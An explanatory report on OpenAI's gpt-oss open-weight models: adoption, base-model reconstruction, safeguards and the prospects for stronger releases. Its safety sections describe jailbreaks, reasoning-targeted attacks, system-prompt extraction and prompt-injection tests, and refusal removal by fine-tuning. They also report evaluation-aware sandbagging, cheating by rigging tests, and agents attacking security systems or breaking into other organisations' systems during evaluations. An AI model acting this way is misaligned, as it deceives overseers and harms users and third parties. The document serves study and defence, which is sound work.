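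OpenAI responded by publishing a compatibility test that hosts could run to check features such as tool requests. This was more useful than a list of correct outputs, because a language model can answer the same question in different ways. Users could also run OpenAI's tests. Willison ran gpt-oss-20b on the 30 AIME questions eight times each on his laptop, which took about three and a half hours.

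Hosting errors probably made some early reviews too harsh. When Ihle first ran the WeirdML benchmark through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% and gpt-oss-20b scored 30.0%. On Fireworks, they scored 40.2% and 35.9%.

The differences were harder to notice in everyday use. On 6 August, Liang gave four hosts one writing task and one programming task and found broadly similar quality, though with only two or three attempts at each task. Speed differed far more, from 47–114 tokens per second on Together.ai to 522–757 on Cerebras. Hosting errors cannot explain the models' poor factual knowledge, because OpenAI measured that weakness itself.

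### Recovering a base model from gpt-oss-20b

Raschka regretted that OpenAI had withheld the base models, because researchers who study reasoning often want to start from a model that has not yet learned to reason. Within two weeks of the launch, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, tried to reconstruct a base model.

Clever prompts did not work, so Morris turned to fine-tuning. He reasoned that most of what gpt-oss-20b had learned in pre-training must still be in its weights, and that a small change might be enough to bring back the old behaviour. His method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a compact correction to them:

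new table of weights = original table + *B* × *A*

*B* is a tall, narrow table of numbers and *A* is a short, wide one. Multiplying them gives a correction the same size as the original table, but training adjusts only the numbers in *A* and *B*. A table of 2,880 by 2,880 weights holds about 8.3 million numbers. For a correction of rank 16, *A* and *B* each hold 2,880 × 16 numbers, about 92,000 in total, or 1.1% as many as the original table.

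Morris, posting as jxm, corrected only three of the model's 24 layers. In *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he puts the correction at about 60 million trainable numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's parameters. He trained them for 1,500 steps on ordinary web pages, then merged the correction into the weights.

The training used about 20,000 documents and took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025). That is 768 hours of processor time, less than 0.5% of the amount OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-20b.

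The new model wrote natural-looking text without a chain of thought. When Morris gave it "What is the capital of France?", it produced a list of further quiz questions, as a web page might. It also complied with some dangerous requests that the original refused. The model kept traces of OpenAI's later training and could still act as an assistant or work through a problem if the prompt was formatted as a conversation.

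Morris said he had recovered, with some error, the base model's "distribution", meaning the probabilities it gives to possible next words. He did not claim to have recovered OpenAI's original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error in the recovered distribution without the real base model. Fine-tuning on web pages would teach almost any model to write more like a web page, so the output's style is weak evidence of recovery.

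The model's recall of books is better evidence. Morris tested it on six excerpts from copyrighted books, and it reproduced passages from three of them word for word. It is unlikely to have learned them from 20,000 assorted web documents, so they were probably in OpenAI's training data. This also bears on the suspicion about synthetic data, because it implies that OpenAI's training text included some human writing, either the books themselves or pages that quoted them. The experiment does not show how much human writing there was.

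### How many people downloaded the models?

One day after their release, gpt-oss-120b was the 43rd most-liked model of all time on Hugging Face and gpt-oss-20b was 61st, according to AI World. Interest continued well beyond the launch.

| Date | Period counted | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2025 | Previous month | 5.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 23 May 2026 | Since release | 68.3 million | 37.8 million |
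| Mid-June 2026 | Previous month | 4.87 million | 3.99 million |

The October and May figures come from Lambert and Brand, and the June figures from Hugging Face's listings for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. From release to 23 May, gpt-oss-20b averaged about 7 million downloads a month and gpt-oss-120b about 4 million. By June, downloads of gpt-oss-20b had therefore fallen below its average, while those of gpt-oss-120b were holding steady.

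Each model was the most downloaded in its size class in May. Among models with 10 to 50 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b had nearly twice as many downloads as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had come out almost a year earlier. gpt-oss-120b had six times as many downloads as the second most downloaded model with 100 to 250 billion parameters.

Lambert and Brand also compared models at the same age, because older models have had longer to accumulate downloads. Their Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same number of days after release. gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after six months. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model in the same class, started at 4.2 but dropped to 0.8 within three months. gpt-oss-120b's scores are somewhat inflated because few models of its size had been popular, but they show that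 people kept downloading it after the initial excitement.

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had reached 942 million downloads, largely from its many small models, while OpenAI had 79 million. In December 2025, five Qwen3 models together had more downloads than OpenAI and five other developers combined, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026). OpenAI's two models were by then getting about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's.

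Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests the model's files, so an automated test that fetches gpt-oss-20b every night adds about 30 a month. Lambert and Brand warn that such tests inflate the figures particularly for small models, and perhaps more for new designs. But a company can download gpt-oss-120b once and run it on its own servers for thousands of employees.

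### Fine-tuned versions and hosted use

Developers quickly began modifying the models. By 14 August 2025, nine days after the launch, Hugging Face listed 125 fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b, according to jxm's page. But gpt-oss did not become a common starting point for new models. In February 2026, 69% of the new modified models that Lambert and Brand counted were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama. Interconnects did not list OpenAI among the five developers whose models people modified most.

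The missing base models may be part of the reason. Fine-tuning was also awkward, since tools for mixture-of-experts models were immature. Morris told VentureBeat that the software he used crashed often, and he had to write his own program to save his progress.

gpt-oss was widely available from hosting companies. An undated comparison by Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosts for gpt-oss-120b, including Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google Vertex. Microsoft also offered a version of gpt-oss-20b for Windows computers. An organisation that already rented computing from one of the big cloud companies could therefore use an OpenAI model there without running the weights itself.

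Chinese models received most of the hosted use of open models, at least on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese developers had 72.7% of the traffic among its leading open models in January 2026, which left at most 27.3% for gpt-oss and all other non-Chinese models. By August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models had open weights, according to Mozilla, and seven of those eight were Chinese, so at most one was a gpt-oss model. OpenRouter's figures exclude requests sent directly to Amazon or Microsoft and models that people run privately, so gpt-oss may be more popular than they suggest.

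### Testing hardware

gpt-oss is convenient for comparing computers because everyone can run the same weights. If gpt-oss-120b is three times as fast on one service as on another, the difference has to come from the chips, the software or how busy the service is. In Artificial Analysis' comparison at the low reasoning level, Cerebras produced 1,652 tokens per second, SambaNova 679 and Groq 473. All three companies design their own chips, so the test gives customers a way to compare them on the same job.

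Altman said at launch that the smaller model could run on a phone, and in October 2025 the company Nexa AI showed it running on an Android phone with a Snapdragon chip. The phone needed at least 16 GB of memory, and Willison noted that the newest iPhone had only 12 GB. The same month, Lambert and Brand said the gpt-oss models were among the first they would try on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI.

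In security tests of gpt-oss-20b, ndurner found that results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between setups. Two teams testing the same model could get different results because of the software they used, so researchers who use gpt-oss in experiments have to describe their setup carefully.

### Early forecasts and later use

Willison wrote at launch that OpenAI probably now had the best open-weight models, but a day later he added Artificial Analysis' results, which showed otherwise. Lambert and Brand described the models as plagued by technical problems at first but reported very strong feedback from users by October.

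Mowshowitz guessed in August 2025 that people would find little use for the models, though he said he was unsure. Given the downloads, that guess looks too pessimistic. Breunig expected small, fast models to handle most routine steps, which fits the later figures better. Interconnects tentatively suggested that gpt-oss had benefited from unmet business demand for cheap, specialised models that work well with tools.

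The critics were still right about the models' knowledge, and by November 2026 newer models were far ahead in general ability. These weaknesses mattered little to someone who needed to sort emails or extract figures from documents on a private computer. The download figures do not show how many people used the models this way, or how many download requests came from automated tests.

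## How well did the built-in safeguards hold before and after release?

gpt-oss usually refused a single dangerous request, even one written to trick it. Attackers did much better over a long conversation, or when the model was working as an agent that carries out tasks. Both models were also worse than o4-mini at keeping to a developer's rules when a user tried to override them. The safeguards apply only to the weights as OpenAI released them, and at least one public version with weaker refusals appeared within two weeks. Little public evidence connects gpt-oss with real harm, but people can run it without anyone watching.

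### How OpenAI trained the models to refuse

OpenAI used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. The model first trains on example answers whose chains of thought apply the relevant rule to the request. The prompts leave out the rules, so the model has to learn them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules. Learning the rules directly, instead of guessing them from examples of refusals, is meant to help the model handle requests unlike any in its training.

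Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, found that almost all of gpt-oss-20b's refusals followed one pattern. The chain of thought restated the request, labelled it disallowed, often citing "policy", and ended with a line such as "We must refuse."

OpenAI also trained the models to follow the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of system, developer and user messages in the harmony format. A company that hosts gpt-oss may let developers add their own message to every conversation, and a careless or hostile developer could use it to switch off the safeguards. Users could likewise tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples of such conflicts to follow the higher-ranked message.

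OpenAI's hosted products have further protections outside the model, and OpenAI warned that some companies using gpt-oss would have to add their own safeguards to match them. It called its document on gpt-oss a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the models.

### Scores on dangerous requests and jailbreaks

On OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category. Recent models all score too high on this test for it to show differences between them, so OpenAI also used a harder set of longer conversations that resemble real use and had another language model grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of safe answers in five of the harder set's 11 categories.

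| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 83.2 | 81.9 | 69.5 |
| Sexual content about minors | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| Self-harm instructions | 91.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |

Of the 11 categories, gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine, tied in one and did worse only on violent wrongdoing. gpt-oss-20b beat o4-mini in seven and lost in four, by ten points on violent wrongdoing and by half a point or less on the other three. OpenAI chose these conversations to be difficult, so gpt-oss-120b's 31% rate of unsafe answers on non-violent wrongdoing is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

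OpenAI added known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to dangerous requests on four subjects. gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 96.0% to 98.2%, and o4-mini 97.4% to 99.1%. These are good scores, but attackers can invent new jailbreaks or keep trying over several messages.

### Conflicting instructions

The models did worse when messages conflicted. In one test, a system message told the model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it write the phrase anyway. In other tests, the model had to protect a password or keep its system message secret. The scores show how often the model resisted, as a percentage.

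| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting the "access granted" trick | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withholding a phrase, system rule | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Withholding a password, system rule | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| Withholding a phrase, developer rule | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
| Withholding a password, developer rule | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

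gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini only on the last test, and gpt-oss-20b beat it on none. gpt-oss-120b was furthest behind on keeping the system message secret, where it failed about 17% of the time and o4-mini less than 1%. gpt-oss-20b was furthest behind on the "access granted" trick, where it failed about 36% of the time and o4-mini about 8%.

OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why. It added that a developer who discovers a jailbreak can rely less on a new rule in the system message to stop it. OpenAI suggested fine-tuning the models to resist such attacks, which is realistic for a company with machine-learning staff but less so for a small business that rents access from a host.

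OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-5 Mini to handle conflicting instructions. This version resisted malicious instructions hidden in tool results, including some that the ordinary version followed. Existing copies of gpt-oss do not benefit from that work unless someone retrains them.

### Why OpenAI put no direct pressure on the chain of thought

OpenAI did not reward or penalise gpt-oss for what it wrote in its chain of thought, to avoid teaching it to hide its reasoning. Suppose a model fixing a program plans to cheat by rigging the tests. If training penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Not mentioning it may be easier to learn, and anyone reading the reasoning would then miss the cheating. OpenAI had also joined other AI companies in a position paper urging developers to consider how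 their decisions affect the ability to monitor a model's reasoning.

Because gpt-oss shows its full chain of thought, a developer who builds an agent on it can have a second model read that reasoning before the agent acts. If the agent is about to send a customer's records to a stranger, for example, the second model can block the action and alert a person.

OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise the raw reasoning before showing it to users, because it may be false or offensive. An application that displays the reasoning needs to check it as well as the final answer.

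Leaving the chain of thought alone does not guarantee that it will be informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, studied the question using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

*I*(*C*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *C*)

Here *C* is the chain of thought and *O* is the output. *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and *H*(*O* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. For example, suppose the output is whether a program cheats, and half of programs do. The initial uncertainty is one bit. If the chain of thought always reveals whether the program cheats, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If reading the chain of thought doesn't change the uncertainty, the mutual information is zero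 and no monitor can use it to detect cheating.

Anwar and colleagues show that mutual information above zero is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information or may judge it badly. They also found that reasoning can become obscure without any training pressure against it. OpenAI's decision therefore removed only one known cause of hidden reasoning, direct training pressure. Rewarding good answers still affects the reasoning that leads to them.

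*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues for training models to reason in ways a monitor can use. Its method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one. The method made safety-related behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks, even for models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand. If the method works widely, OpenAI's restraint was a sensible precaution in 2025, but developers can now do better.

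### What researchers learned from the visible reasoning

Roe and colleagues spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and judged it "exceptionally robust" to prompt-only attacks. But they also built an attack targeting its reasoning, which worked on about 85% of harmful test requests when they could retry with different wordings. They counted any non-trivial harmful information as a success and said a stricter standard would have given a much lower rate.

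The chains of thought helped show what went wrong. They mentioned policy in about 75% of refusals but only about 30% of answers that complied. Small changes in wording could reverse the decision, and the model sometimes invented a new policy that allowed the request. In one case it planned to comply and then refused, so a monitor reading its chain of thought would have predicted the wrong answer, although the error was harmless.

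Roe and colleagues also used the model's frequent references to policy to guide the design of their attack. Visible reasoning therefore helps attackers as well as monitors, and OpenAI cannot hide it later because the weights are open.

*Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) found related problems in the same model. Its chain of thought sometimes got stuck in loops, and its decisions became unpredictable when a request mixed allowed and disallowed content. The form of an argument could also matter more to the model than its substance. Like the Chicago team's study, the paper found that the model strongly resisted standard harmful prompts.

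### The public red-teaming contest

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. On launch day, OpenAI opened a red-teaming contest for gpt-oss-20b with a $500,000 prize fund, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Weedon (2025) explained in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that participants had to find vulnerabilities nobody had identified before.

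MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people in over 600 teams took part in the challenge. A team from MCML, a German research centre, placed in the top 20 with a project on systemic weaknesses in safeguards that depend on reasoning. Fifteen teams later presented their work at an online symposium.

The blogger Nils Durner (ndurner) received an honourable mention in a safety evaluation competition on gpt-oss. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, he singled out a project by Charles Ye and a partner, which found that gpt-oss-20b could treat a user's text as its own reasoning about policy. Ye and his partner supported this by examining the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. The weakness also appeared in o4-mini, so the contest exposed a problem in a hosted model as well.

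Durner's own entry, described in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, found that the model's obedience to the instruction hierarchy was "brittle", which agrees with OpenAI's scores. It also reported evaluation-aware sandbagging, meaning the model performed differently when a task looked like a test. If that is common, scores from obvious tests may not predict how the model behaves in real use.

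Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, concluded that companies should govern the whole agent built on a model as well as the model itself. It sells a product for this, but independent tests of gpt-oss as an agent support its conclusion.

OpenAI held the contest after publishing the weights, so the findings could not improve the copies that people already had. The findings could still help developers build better filters and help OpenAI train later models. A private contest before the launch would have let OpenAI fix the problems first, though fewer people could have taken part.

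### Independent robustness tests

Cisco tested both models in 2026 using only prompts. It tried both single messages and conversations in which the attacker could adjust the request after each reply.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 7.24% | 14.17% |
| Several messages | 61.22% | 79.59% |

The larger model resisted better in both tests, but persistent attacks still succeeded against it more often than not. OpenAI's related models for classifying content, gpt-oss-safeguard, did even worse, although OpenAI does not intend them for chat. Cisco sells protection for AI systems and recommended its own product, so it had an interest in finding weaknesses. It acknowledged that filters, monitoring and limits on use would probably reduce the attacks' success rates.

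Cisco gives no sample sizes, but its percentages for longer conversations would all fit a test of 98 attacks per model. If so, the 61% figure could be off by about ten points either way, but it would still be far above the rate for single messages.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b as an agent. Direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, succeeded 70.0% of the time. Indirect attacks, which plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded 32.8% of the time. The model refused openly malicious code more reliably, but it often agreed to steal credentials or weaken access controls when the request presented this as legitimate work. It was substantially less safe than every proprietary model in the comparison, but some of those, including GPT-5.2, were newer, so the gap is not only due to open versus closed weights.

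Other tests were more favourable. *aiXamine* (2026) placed gpt-oss-120b among the strongest open-weight models on safety alignment, at or above the level of proprietary models. That part of its assessment largely measures refusals and the handling of harmful content, while DTap measures what an agent does with tools, so a model can do well on the first and poorly on the second.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with four American models, including gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreaking technique, the American models answered 8% of overtly malicious requests, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94%. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. Neither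 source gives a separate figure for gpt-oss. The Commerce Department presented the evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary AI", but that presentation alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The comparison also matters for marginal risk, because someone who wants an open model that answers dangerous questions does not need to defeat gpt-oss's refusals. R1-0528 was already available, and its refusals were far easier to defeat.

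### How soon did versions without refusals appear?

All of these tests left the weights unchanged. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a newer Chinese model, points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals. Results from prompts alone therefore give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. The same reasoning applies to gpt-oss.

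Within two weeks of the launch, Jack Morris made a reconstructed base model that lost some of the original's refusals as a side effect. Versions made specifically to remove refusals may have appeared earlier. OpenAI had expected people to remove refusals, and its safety study tested a version of the larger model without them.

Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the hosted model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but it could not do the same for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

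### Is there evidence of misuse?

Documented misuse of gpt-oss is hard to find. The best-known candidate is PromptLock, ransomware that the security company ESET reported on 26 August 2025, three weeks after the launch. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment. Infosecurity Magazine reported that PromptLock used a locally run copy of gpt-oss-20b to write scripts during an attack. ESET called it the first known AI-powered ransomware but had not seen it used against real victims.

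PromptLock turned out to be an academic prototype. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) traced it to researchers at New York University, who contacted ESET after the announcement. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* also describes it as part of a study of how language models could carry out such attacks. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), records no actual harm.

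The prototype is evidence that gpt-oss-20b can be part of working malware. It does not show that the model made a new kind of attack possible, since a programmer could have written the scripts in advance.

The shortage of reports is weak evidence that people have not misused the models. OpenAI could catch hackers who used GPT-4 on its servers, but it sees nothing when someone runs gpt-oss privately. Investigators could connect PromptLock with gpt-oss because the software called the model by name, but a phishing email written with gpt-oss and sent from an ordinary account will probably contain no sign of which model wrote it.

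Misuse of gpt-oss could go unnoticed even if it happened many times. If investigators publicly traced 1% of harmful incidents to the model involved, and there had been 50 independent incidents involving gpt-oss, the chance that none would be publicly traced to the model would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true rate.

Some misuse is easier to detect. Casper and colleagues note that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which investigators can find when it circulates. An attack that killed thousands of people would also be investigated heavily. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence that gpt-oss hasn't been used in a large disaster than that it hasn't been used for fraud or small cyberattacks. Even after a disaster, though, investigators might not discover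 that the attacker had used gpt-oss.

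## Could OpenAI release a stronger open-weight model on the same argument?

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that the model met two conditions. It stayed below High capability even after retraining, and it added little to existing open models. A successor could be better than gpt-oss at many things and still meet both conditions, but a model close to OpenAI's best hosted ones would almost certainly fail the first. The open models that OpenAI is known to have released since August 2025 are all specialised.

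### What OpenAI has opened since gpt-oss

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a written policy. A gaming forum, for example, could give one of the models a post and a rule about discussing cheating, and get back a decision and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that ordinary classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so changing a rule means retraining them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum only has to edit the rule.

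OpenAI fine-tuned these models from gpt-oss and published them under the same licence and usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). On an internal test that required correct decisions under several policies at once, they beat gpt-5-thinking, a hosted model. However, they are too slow to check all the content on a large website, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples could be more accurate.

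The next open model was Privacy Filter, which Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) dates to 22 April 2026. It labels and masks personal details in text, such as names, account numbers and passwords, but doesn't write text itself. OpenAI gives its size as 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the full GPT-2, with 50 million active at a time.

Neither release is strong evidence of whether OpenAI would publish the weights of a stronger general model. The safeguard models started from weights that were already public, and Privacy Filter is too small and narrow to raise the concerns in the Preparedness Framework.

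As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released, promised or ruled out a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Its autumn releases included GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator, none of which it described as open-weight. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for "GPT-OSS-2", saying the company had open-sourced nothing since August 2025. Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that a major American lab had just returned to open weights, but did not name the lab.

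Altman has suggested he is interested. According to Frontier Voices' *Open Source*, he said in India in February 2026 that he worried about the United States falling behind on open source and that "we should do more". This account is second-hand, and the quoted words do not commit OpenAI to a particular model or date.

### Would a stronger model stay below High?

Judging roughly from OpenAI's ratings of its hosted models, there may be very little room for a stronger open-weight model in biology. The retrained gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High. But OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology 19 days before it released gpt-oss. A successor could safely be about as capable in biology as o3, or perhaps somewhat more so, but not as capable as ChatGPT agent. Since OpenAI keeps its thresholds secret, outsiders cannot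 tell how far apart those two levels of capability are.

In cybersecurity there was plenty of room in 2025, but OpenAI's hosted models soon used it up.

| Date | OpenAI's assessment in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Every model it had evaluated was well below High |
| February 2026 | It deployed the first model that it treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | It could not rule out that Astra, then in development, was Critical |
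| 1 September 2026 | It rated Astra as Critical |

OpenAI gave the August 2026 warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

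OpenAI based its rating of Astra on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led test, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. gpt-oss, by contrast, had not completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided.

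A successor to gpt-oss could fail the absolute test even if it were much less capable than Astra, because meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions can be enough for a High rating. OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it now plans as though each new model could reach that level.

Wallace and colleagues found that weak general skills had held gpt-oss back at hacking. Stronger general skills, which developers would most want in a successor, would make it a better programming assistant but probably also better at breaking into computers. OpenAI could improve the models' factual knowledge, writing or command of African languages with much less danger.

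### Which safeguards would survive a release?

OpenAI can offer High and Critical models on its own servers because it adds safeguards. Most of Astra's safeguards would be lost or easy to remove if OpenAI published the weights.

| Safeguard for Astra | What would happen to it after a release |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | It would remain in the original weights, but an attacker could remove it by fine-tuning |
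| Classifiers that check requests and answers | Each user would decide whether to run them |
| Stricter limits for high-risk accounts | There would be no accounts to restrict |
| Investigating misuse and disrupting those responsible | OpenAI could not see private use |
| Giving only selected people the strongest cyber abilities | Anyone with a copy could pass it on |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning and stopping unauthorised actions | Each user would decide whether to do this |

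Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement for a hosted model, but an attacker with the weights could train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

Some of the training would still help honest users. OpenAI's agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the company also wants to prevent models from causing harm on their own initiative. It therefore tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra would keep this restraint after a release unless someone trained it away.

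Honest users could also add their own classifiers. For example, a company can run gpt-oss-safeguard beside another open model and block requests that break the company's policy, but an attacker would leave it out.

Hosted safeguards can disrupt legitimate users, which makes open weights more attractive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections may mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work has nothing to do with security. Hosted safeguards would not interrupt anyone running a downloaded model, whether a security researcher or a criminal.

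### Would it add much to existing open models?

The marginal test has become easier to pass because other open models have improved. Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Mozilla had estimated the overall gap at 4.4 months in September. OpenAI could therefore release a model far better than gpt-oss-120b that was still no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

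The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). By that estimate, the best open models in October were roughly as good as the best closed models of March or April. OpenAI had already deployed the first model it rated High in cybersecurity in February, so the best open models may now be at that level too. This inference is rough because Epoch AI did not use OpenAI's thresholds, and OpenAI may have rated its February model cautiously.

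If the inference is right, the absolute test would now decide whether a new OpenAI model passes on cybersecurity. A model that matched the best open models at hacking would pass the marginal test, because it would add little to what attackers already have, but it would fail the absolute test because it would be High. A model below High would pass both tests, since it would be weaker at hacking than models people can already download.

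The marginal test is harder to judge in biology. gpt-oss had a small lead over other open models in troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and the general gap between open and closed models does not show whether the others have caught up in this skill. OpenAI would have to repeat its comparisons with current models to find out.

A model can also add to the danger by being easier to run. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026) that Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at gpt-oss's 4.25 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1,490 GB and need at least 19 processors with 80 GB of memory each, while gpt-oss-120b needs one.

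According to Mozilla, the best model that could run on a single processor in September scored 23 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis' index, while the best that could run on one server scored ten points below. A single-processor model from OpenAI that closed much of the 23-point gap would give people with modest equipment abilities that previously required a server. It could do this without outscoring the best existing open models, so OpenAI would need to compare it with models of similar size as well as with the best models overall.

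The marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's framework is unlikely to help OpenAI release a stronger open-weight model. OpenAI's safeguards would have to remain more protective than those of the developer that had already released a High model. That is difficult when attackers can remove most of the safeguards from both models. To use the clause, OpenAI would also have to abandon the argument it made for gpt-oss.

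### How small additions can reach a dangerous level

A marginal test has a weakness even when everyone applies it honestly. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any one of them being a clear jump. This can happen because each release raises the baseline for judging the next, and withdrawing a model can't lower it again.

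Suppose researchers could measure danger on a single scale, with High at 80 points and the best open model at 60. Also suppose that each developer releases a model only if it scores no more than four points above the best open model available at the time.

| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added to the original 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Developer B | 68 | 4 | 8 |
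| Developer C | 72 | 4 | 12 |
| Developer D | 76 | 4 | 16 |
| Developer E | 80 | 4 | 20 |

All five follow the rule, and together they reach High. Imprecise tests make the combined increase harder to notice. If the margin of error is five points, each developer can report that its model is not measurably more dangerous than the last. Some tests in OpenAI's study had margins of several points.

OpenAI's absolute test would stop it from releasing the fifth model. If OpenAI allowed for the five-point margin, it would also hold back the fourth, since a model that scores 76 might have a true score of 81. But the test would not stop OpenAI from acting as developer A, and the other developers could then fine-tune its model or learn from the model's published reasoning. It also would not stop developer E, unless that company had a similar limit.

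Developers could instead measure every release against the same starting point. If they allowed no more than ten points above the original 60, releases would stop at developer C. But this works only if nearly everyone agrees to it. Once someone has released a model at 76, a company that withholds one at 72 gives up the benefits of releasing it and prevents little harm.

OpenAI defines High capability in biology against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Its cybersecurity threshold is less fixed because it refers to well-defended targets, and defences change.

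### Could better protections make room for a stronger model?

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks. A developer can attempt this by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model, then adjusting the weights so that the fine-tuning achieves less.

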